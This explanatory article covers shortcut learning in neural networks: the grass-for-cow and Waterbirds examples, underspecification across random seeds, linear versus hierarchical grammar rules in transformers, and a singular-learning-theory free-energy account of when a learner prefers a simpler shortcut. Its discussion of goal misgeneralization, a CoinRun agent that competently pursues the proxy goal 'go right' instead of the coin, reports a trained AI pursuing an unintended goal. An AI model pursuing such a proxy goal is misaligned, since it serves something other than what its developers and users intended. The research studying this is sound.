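# Shortcuts and proxy goals as early, simple phases of neural network training

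## What are shortcuts, proxy goals and learning phases?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, rather than writing down the rule the network should apply. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the examples. Usually many different rules would match the same examples, and training often settles on one that the developers did not intend. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in general.

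The usual example of a shortcut is detecting grass to identify cows. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) can get most of them right this way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on pictures of cows. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one picture of cows at the seaside, the top labels were things like water and beach and included no animals. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

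Three pictures are weak evidence, so they also ran a much larger test with camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras fixed at one spot in the wild. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region, with much the same animals. The background can't explain the whole increase, because when they cropped every picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, and the rate at the new locations was still more than double. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

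Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where a network, called an agent, acts in an environment and learns from rewards. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles, because it had learned to go right.

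### Shortcut features and proxy goals

A shortcut feature is an input property that predicts the label in training but not in general, such as the grass. The intended feature is the property the designers want the network to use, here the cow itself. Many papers call these the "spurious" and "core" features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, with "spurious" more common for accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" for features that a network picks up easily.

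The current use of the word "shortcut" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The phenomenon was already known by other names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Geirhos and colleagues argued that many separate failures had one underlying cause. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, the network could make reasonably good predictions without much information about lungs.

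For agents, the matching terms are intended goal and proxy goal. A proxy goal rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but different behaviour elsewhere. In CoinRun, "go right" is a proxy for "get the coin". Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from plain incompetence because the agent can still perform well, as the CoinRun agent does when it plays the level. "Goal" here means a summary of behaviour, and more than one summary can fit. In the first experiment, an agent heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would have looked the same as one heading right, so Langosco and colleagues needed further tests before they could favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

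The later arguments depend heavily on shortcut-breaking examples. These are training examples on which the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers, such as a cow on a beach or a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along. They are easy to count in Waterbirds, a widely used dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training pictures of each kind of bird have the matching background. The other 5%, roughly 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, are shortcut-breaking examples, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

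### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Developers normally set some examples aside at random before training, then measure the network's accuracy on this held-out data afterwards. This works well for catching a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but poorly for catching a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same source in the same proportions. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, nearly every held-out cow does too. The proportions may be quite different where the network is used, and the held-out score doesn't measure its accuracy there.

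Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task. One uses shape, another uses the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and a third uses position. Held-out pictures follow the same layout, so all three rules classify them correctly, however many are tested. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

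Shortcut-breaking examples never occur in that task. Waterbirds has a few, so a held-out test contains a few as well, but they hardly affect the average. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, since such pictures are 56 out of 4,795. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the same proportions as the training data. They also sorted the test pictures into the four combinations of bird and background, and accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four. They had to know in advance which shortcut to look for to find the problem.

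In that experiment, the network labelled all of its training pictures correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but it didn't learn a rule that worked reliably on new exceptions. So training a network on examples that break the shortcut doesn't guarantee that it will use the intended feature, even if it classifies those examples correctly.

The remedy is to test on data from a different distribution, but the results need careful interpretation. The CounterAnimal dataset, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, sorts photographs of 45 kinds of animal into common settings and uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to text, does markedly worse on the uncommon settings, and the dataset's creators concluded that it relies partly on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) checked this by masking regions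 of each picture to see which ones affected CLIP's answer. The model tested got 46.6% of the pictures with uncommon settings wrong and 32.1% of those with common ones, but the share of errors that could be traced to the background was similar, at about 7% and 6%. Confusions between similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah, were far more common.

CLIP may still rely on backgrounds. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place each of 33 kinds of object against 20 backgrounds, accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with almost no fall for some kinds and more than 50% for others. Some of the fall may come from the editing, since artificial pictures can be harder to classify whatever the background. But the unevenness suggests that background reliance is a property of particular categories more than of a model as a whole. The CounterAnimal result also shows that a fall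 in accuracy alone doesn't establish a shortcut.

### Loss, gradient descent and the posterior

To ask why a network learns one rule before another, one needs a measure of how well a rule fits. That measure is the loss. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct label:

$$\ell_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

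Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $w$ stands for all the parameters. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the example adds 0.01 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

Suppose half the training pictures show waterbirds and half landbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background. A classifier that uses only the background does best by assigning 95% probability to the matching bird, which gives a loss of about 0.20. Assigning 50% to each bird gives 0.69, and recognizing the birds perfectly gives a loss near zero, so the shortcut achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. If 99.9% of the birds are on matching backgrounds, the shortcut's loss drops to about 0.008, and learning to recognize the birds can reduce it very little further.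 The difference between the shortcut's loss and the intended solution's is called the loss gap, and it shrinks as examples that break the shortcut get rarer.

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which start at random values. Each step takes a small random batch of examples, computes the loss on it, calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this with new batches, often over many passes through the data. The procedure is local because each step depends on the slope at the current parameters, not on whether better solutions exist elsewhere.

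The posterior comes from Bayesian statistics and describes an idealised learner. This learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings, which plays a role like that of the random starting point in ordinary training. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability of the observed labels under that setting, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The posterior changes when more examples arrive, but it has no training time because the learner takes no steps.

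A region of parameter space can have high posterior probability because its best settings fit the data very well, or because it contains many settings that fit nearly as well as its best. Each new example multiplies the advantage of a better fit. With few examples, a region with many such settings can therefore be more probable even if it fits somewhat worse, but with enough examples the better-fitting region becomes more probable. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the account examined in the coming sections, makes this tradeoff exact. It measures a solution's complexity by the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings fit almost equally well, and combines fit and complexity into one score, the free energy.

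No one can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, and gradient descent does not sample from it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the theory to argue that training may favour simple and unwanted solutions. They concede that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable parameters under the posterior, but they still consider the theory a useful guide because of experiments with small networks.

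### Phases

A phase is a region of parameter space with one characteristic kind of solution. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied an example small enough to analyze exactly. Their network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. When plotted, the weights of its typical solutions form regular polygons. The pentagon solution represents five of the six inputs and drops the other, while the hexagon represents all six. The pentagon is simpler but has a higher loss (0.069, against 0.048 for the hexagon).

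For the idealised learner, a phase is the region that holds most of the posterior at a given number of examples. As that number grows, the posterior can jump from one polygon to another, which is called a Bayesian phase transition. In a training run, a phase is a region where the parameters stay for a while. The loss remains flat during that time, then falls abruptly as the weights shift to a different polygon, which is called a dynamical transition. Chen and colleagues saw both kinds of transition, and both went from simple solutions with high loss towards complex ones with low loss. The resemblance is suggestive, but Bayesian transitions happen as the number of examples grows, while dynamical transitions happen over training steps.

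### The question in two halves

If a shortcut is a phase in this sense, the first question is whether networks learn it early because it is simpler at nearly the same loss. Some evidence already suggests that networks do learn shortcuts first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a few passes through the data, accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, compared with 60.0% after full training with the same set-up. We would expect this if the network first learns to use the background and later relies on it less.

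The reason for this order is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", which is close to circular unless someone can measure ease without looking at what the network learned. They also pointed out that ease depends on the network, since a convolutional network largely ignores where in the picture a shape appears and so could not have used position to tell stars from moons. One possible measure of ease is simplicity as singular learning theory defines it. But a background also fills more of the picture than a bird does, and Hermann and colleagues found that an image network favoured whichever of two equally predictive objects covered more pixels. Networks may therefore learn the background first because it produces a stronger training signal rather than because it is simpler.

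For the idealised learner, the number of examples decides whether training leaves the shortcut, provided that the loss gap is not zero. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) in place of loss, so a simple policy with a proxy goal could be favoured over a better but more complex one when experience is limited. Real training runs often reuse a fixed set of examples, and it is far from obvious that more steps on the same data have the same effect as more data.

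## What happens when the shortcut and the intended solution fit the training data equally well?

Suppose a bird dataset contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, so the loss gap is exactly zero. To see what follows from that, reduce each picture to two binary features, the bird and the background. Only four kinds of picture are possible:

| Bird | Background | Share of training pictures | Answer from the bird | Answer from the background |
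|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | water | 50% | waterbird | waterbird |
| landbird | land | 50% | landbird | landbird |
| waterbird | land | 0% | waterbird | landbird |
| landbird | water | 0% | landbird | waterbird |

The intended rule uses the bird and the shortcut uses the background. They disagree only on the bottom two rows, which never occur in training. If both rules answer with the same confidence, every training picture adds the same amount to both losses, and the training labels are equally probable under either rule:

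$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{intended})}{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{shortcut})} = 1 \quad \text{for every } n$$

A million more pictures from the same source would leave this ratio at 1. Other rules also fit the training data perfectly, such as one that answers "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water, or one that answers "landbird" only for a landbird on land.

This is underspecification, where several solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a whole training procedure if it could return many different networks with equivalent held-out scores.

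An exact tie has no examples that break the shortcut, while a near tie has a few, which make the loss gap small but positive. More data can eventually resolve a near tie, because these examples accumulate, but never an exact one. The two can be hard to tell apart in a small sample. If one picture in 10,000 breaks the shortcut, a collection of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a collection of 100,000 will contain about ten.

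When the shortcut fails on a few training pictures, a large network can still fit the training set as well as the intended solution does, by using the shortcut for most pictures and memorising the exceptions. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained may have done something like this, since it fitted the exceptions in its training set but often failed on new exceptions.

Sometimes the shortcut fits better than the intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have a higher loss, and more data of the same kind would only make the advantage of using the ink clearer. They call this a structural failure and expect two identically trained networks to share it. When the shortcut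 and the intended solution fit equally well, identically trained networks can differ.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example of a tie is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. At the peak, by the model's usual formula, about 15% of the population is infectious in the first case and 48% in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which pair they got. Counts from later in the epidemic would separate the pairs, but more precise early counts wouldn't.

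### Same training, same score, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues looked for ties in real networks by training the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They checked that the copies had nearly the same held-out score, then gave them stress tests, each using inputs chosen to probe one behaviour.

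Fifty separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Thirty copies of a larger classifier with far more pretraining data had the same problem, although their accuracy varied most on pictures with reduced contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

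The language experiments come closer to testing a specific shortcut. BERT is a language model that developers pretrain on a large body of general text and then fine-tune, or train further, on a specific task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 fine-tuned networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The shortcut is to guess from stereotypes about who does which job. D'Amour and colleagues measured each network's reliance on it by correlating the network's gender associations for occupations with the real share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and on a sentence-similarity task it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Networks with stronger stereotypes were barely more accurate, if at all, so the task didn't require the stereotypes.

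The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of an eye-disease classifier varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary more on some skin types, but only one of four comparisons gave a low p-value, 0.03. Four comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about one time in nine.

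This method can also miss a tie, because if every seed leads to the same shortcut, the copies' predictions will agree. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their test conservative.

### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Both outcomes appear in an earlier experiment. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples.

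One shortcut for this task is word overlap: answer "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A diagnostic dataset called HANS contains many examples built to break this shortcut and two related ones. On the word-overlap examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. It varied by sentence type:

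| What separates the two sentences | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| A prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so most runs relied on the shortcut to some degree, and even the best were only modestly above chance. Every run failed on passives. The seed mattered a great deal for some kinds of sentence and hardly at all for others.

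The shortcut and the intended solution fit MNLI almost equally well at best, because some of its examples contradict the shortcut. In one, the first sentence says that a man leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the second swaps the two horses. All 100 runs got this example wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many local minima that are about equally attractive, so small accidents of training determine where a run ends up. They didn't measure this directly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that runs that did well on word overlap and runs that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss. This is consistent with phases being distinct regions of parameter space, but it doesn't explain why a run enters one basin rather than the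 other.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. HANS scores again varied widely, and a run's MNLI score barely predicted its HANS score (a rank correlation of 0.07). Some of the differences came from pretraining, before the network had seen any of the sentence pairs.

### Two grammar rules for the same sentences

Experiments on grammar make it less clear that networks usually learn the surface rule when both rules fit the training data equally well. English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a linear rule that moves the first auxiliary gives the right question. So does a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause and therefore depends on how the clauses nest. The two rules give different questions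 for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule incorrectly produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Researchers can generate a training set in which every question fits both the linear and the hierarchical rule, then test the network on sentences that only the hierarchical rule gets right. A network that has learned the linear rule scores 100% on ordinary test questions and 0% on those sentences. Early results for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, were discouraging. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for the linear rule and found no evidence that the architecture favours grammatical structure.

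Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that the earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Researchers had ended training once accuracy on ordinary held-out questions levelled off, a common way to save computation. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each of five network depths. Their best depth averaged below 40% on the separating questions at the usual stopping point and nearly 90% by the end. On a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, the average rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. They called this delayed change structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to do well on new ones.

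So a shortcut that looks settled may be temporary, even when no question in the training set contradicts it. But only networks of intermediate depth usually learned the hierarchical rule, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The two solutions were also tied only in accuracy. Their losses may not have been equal throughout, because a network that gets every answer right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

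### The influence of the other training data

A bigger complication is that the training data does include nested clauses. Only half of the 100,000 training examples in the question dataset are questions. In the other half the network copies a statement, and some of those statements are like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The copies never show which auxiliary to move, so the questions remain ambiguous.

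In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that the training objective affects which rule a network learns from these sentences. They compared five objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word from the words before it, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Unlike an objective that scores only the output, language modelling directly trains the network to predict the words of the original statement too, and tracking the clauses may help with that.

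Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested the effect of the data most directly in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They kept all the questions and changed only the copied statements, training 50 seeds on each version. The important feature was centre embedding, where a clause separates a subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does above. When they removed the statements with centre embedding, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured that rule. In both cases, every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

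Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and finished with accuracy close to 100% or 0% on the separating questions. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy on these questions swung throughout training while ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five distinct sentence structures, the networks handled familiar structures correctly but didn't extend the rule to new ones. With five to twenty structures, training was unstable, and with at least fifty, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

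Qin and colleagues concluded that structural grokking comes from this competition. When the data favor only one rule, they wrote, the network learns that rule immediately. If that is right, even these small transformers learn the surface rule first only with some mixtures of data. The experiments used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, so it's unclear how far the exact thresholds apply to natural language.

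A follow-up suggests that the split between seeds also occurs outside grammar. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers up to 35 digits long, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. A general method of addition and one that fails on longer numbers can fit such training examples equally well. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the networks got larger, so a researcher who trained only one network per size could easily mistake a lucky seed for an ability that appears suddenly at a certain size.

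Evidence from outside the tied task doesn't always have much effect. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence in one language could resolve a tie in another. The tied rules were that a verb agrees with its subject and that it agrees with the nearest noun. They trained small language models on a first language, with or without sentences that distinguish the rules, and then on English text with such sentences removed. On their main English test, where guessing scores 50%, including the distinguishing sentences in German raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.5%. Including them in Japanese added only half a percentage point. Even when the first language was also English, accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 61.5%, and the transfer failed when the two stages of English had separate vocabularies. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the copied statements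 and the questions used the same words, which may be part of why the copies had such a strong influence.

### What is left to explain

A network that follows one rule can still contain the other. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads, the components that move information between words, and recovered separate subnetworks for the linear and hierarchical rules from the same trained network. Both subnetworks persisted through training when the training questions fit both rules, but they disappeared as separate subnetworks when the researchers added questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) likewise reports that removing attention heads had little effect on accuracy for familiar inputs but could raise or lower it for unfamiliar ones, depending on the type of head.

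When two solutions fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. Some researchers use such ties to measure this bias. For example, *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) trains different architectures on the ambiguous questions and takes the rule each one learns as evidence of its bias. Such evidence needs careful interpretation because, as the results above show, the same architecture can learn either rule depending on its depth, objective, seed and the sentences it copies.

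Measuring a bias also doesn't explain it. Ahuja and colleagues tried to explain it by writing grammars for the competing rules and scoring each on its simplicity and its fit to the data. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and failed to learn it in a case where the linear grammar scored higher. This is only a correlation, and the simplicity of a written grammar needn't match the simplicity of a solution inside a network. Singular learning theory measures the simplicity of the network's solution directly, and predicts that when two solutions fit the data exactly equally well, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. It is still an open question which of the many algorithms that fit the data are selected by training as developers actually do it, and Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on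 this question in *Math for AI Safety*.

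## When does a Bayesian learner prefer the shortcut?

Singular learning theory predicts which solution a Bayesian learner prefers by weighing each solution's loss against its local learning coefficient, λ. This coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss below a cutoff shrinks as that cutoff approaches the minimum.

### Measuring complexity by volume

If a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w² above the minimum, then the values of w with loss within 0.01 of the minimum run from −0.1 to 0.1, an interval of length 0.2. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the length to 0.02. The tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100 and the length by a factor of 10, so the length is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power λ, where λ is 1/2 for this model.

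With two parameters and a loss of a² + b², the near-optimal settings form a disc. Its area is proportional to the tolerance itself, so λ = 1. In the models of classical statistics, each parameter adds 1/2 to λ, so a model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

This rule fails for neural networks because they are "singular", which means roughly that their parameters can often change without changing the function they compute. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. Levine works through this loss with both parameters between −1 and 1. The true value of λ is 1/2, the same as for one ordinary parameter, whereas counting parameters would give 1.

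| Loss above the minimum | Size of the region within 0.01 | Size of the region within 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The area for a²b² falls by a factor of only 6, not 10, because the volume also contains a logarithm. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, allow for this in their definition. Around a local minimum of the loss (averaged over the whole data source, not one sample), let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

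$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is one more than the number of logarithmic factors. The loss a²b² has one such factor, so its m is 2. The other two losses have none, so their m is 1. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves. λ depends on the data source as well as the network, so a solution that is simple on one dataset may be less simple on another.

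For example, Chen and colleagues studied polygon solutions in a network with 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do, and λ is half of that, 8.5. The pentagon doesn't use one of the inputs, so three more parameters can vary freely and λ is 7.

Large networks are too complicated for this kind of counting. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling settings near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average, since a simple solution tolerates more disturbance. They found the estimates accurate for deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinear steps) of up to 100 million parameters, where mathematicians know the exact answer. No exact answer is available for language models, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked the estimates against how far they could compress models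 of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. But Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some very simple polygons, which must be wrong because λ can't be negative.

### The free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region R is proportional to an integral over all the settings in it, and the region's free energy is the negative logarithm of that integral:

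$$F_n(R) = -\log\int_R e^{-n\,\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The function φ is the prior, and a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who developed singular learning theory, proved a formula for this integral when n is large. For a region whose best setting is $w_R$, it gives

$$F_n(R) \approx n\,\ell_n(w_R) + \lambda_R\log n - (m_R-1)\log\log n + c_R$$

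All logarithms here are natural. The first term is the penalty for a poor fit, and it grows in proportion to the number of examples.

The second term penalizes complexity. It arises because nearly all of the region's probability comes from settings whose loss is within a few multiples of 1/n of the region's best. Over n examples, a loss 1/n above the best divides a setting's probability by e, or about 2.7, and a loss 10/n above the best divides it by about 22,000. The volume of settings close enough to the best is roughly proportional to (1/n) to the power λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. A complex solution has a larger penalty because fewer of its settings are that close to the best.

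Urdshals and colleagues derive the same λ log n term from a problem in communication. A sender describes a network to a receiver, then sends the data in a code based on the network's predictions. A more precise description makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. The total length is smallest when the precision is about 1/n, and describing the network that precisely takes a length of about λ log n.

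The remaining terms matter less for large n. Even with a million examples, log log n is only about 2.6. The constant $c_R$ collects everything that doesn't grow with n, including the influence of the prior. We can leave out both for now, although the constant will matter later.

### Subtracting one region from another

Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models. Chen and colleagues credit Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, with using it to choose between regions inside one model, which they call internal model selection. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one.

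Write Δℓ for the loss gap, which is positive when the shortcut fits worse. Let Δλ be the complexity gap, the intended solution's λ minus the shortcut's, which is positive when the shortcut is simpler. Subtracting the two free energies gives the log-odds in favour of the shortcut:

$$\log\frac{p_n(\text{shortcut})}{p_n(\text{intended})} \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n - n\,\Delta\ell$$

The shortcut is ahead when this is positive. If both gaps are positive, the two terms are equal at the critical sample size n*, where

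$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

As a made-up example, suppose Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.02. A complexity gap of 10 would arise if the intended solution had to determine 20 more ordinary parameters than the shortcut. The ratio Δλ/Δℓ is 500, and n* is about 4,170.

| Examples | Shortcut's advantage in simplicity | Shortcut's cost in fit | Log-odds for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
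| 100 | 46 | 2 | +44 |
| 500 | 62 | 10 | +52 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 20 | +49 |
| 4,170 | 83 | 83 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 200 | −108 |

Log-odds of +49 are odds of about 2 × 10²¹ to 1, so at 1,000 examples the learner is all but certain to use the shortcut, even though the intended solution fits better. At 10,000 examples it is all but certain not to. The switch is also abrupt: the shortcut's probability falls from 95% to 5% between about 4,000 and 4,340 examples. (In any actual sample, the loss gap will be a bit above or below its long-run average, which moves the switch earlier or later.)

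The shortcut's lead grows until n reaches Δλ/Δℓ, which is 500 here, and then starts to fall. Someone who doubled a dataset from 200 examples to 400 would see the learner prefer the shortcut more strongly, and might wrongly conclude that more data could never help.

How large the loss gap is depends on how often training examples break the shortcut, which the next section works out.

### Ties, and intended solutions that are simpler

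In an exact tie, Δℓ is zero and only the complexity term is left, so the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow as n to the power Δλ. With Δλ = 10, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 multiplies those odds by ten billion. More data of the same kind therefore strengthens the preference for whichever solution is simpler. If that is the shortcut, there is no n* at which the learner switches to the intended solution. Levine notes that nothing in the theory guarantees that the favoured solution is the intended one.

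This result requires the two solutions to have the same loss on every training example, as they do in the bird dataset with no mismatched backgrounds. Equal average loss isn't enough. If each solution does better on some examples, the difference in total loss varies randomly, typically by an amount proportional to the square root of n. That eventually exceeds any multiple of log n, so the learner's preference would depend on which examples happened to be in the sample.

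If the intended solution is simpler as well as more accurate, Δλ is negative and both terms count against the shortcut. The shortcut then has no phase of its own at any sample size (again leaving out the constants). A network could still learn such a shortcut first, for example because a large background produces a stronger training signal than a small bird, but singular learning theory would be the wrong explanation. This makes the account testable. If networks go through a shortcut phase where the shortcut has the higher λ, something other than this kind of simplicity must be responsible.

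The shortcut can also have the lower loss, as with the surgeons' ink marks in the skin-cancer pictures. With enough data, the learner will then use the shortcut whether or not it is the simpler solution.

### Is the shortcut a local minimum?

The derivation makes the substantial assumption that the shortcut and the intended solution are separate local minima, meaning that no small change to the parameters of either one lowers its loss. This fails if a network that relies entirely on the background could lower its loss straight away by giving a little weight to the bird's shape. The shortcut is then a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Levine points out that the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the saddle's by no more than a given tolerance doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance tightens, so λ as defined above doesn't exist there. He lists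 finding a suitable replacement as an open problem.

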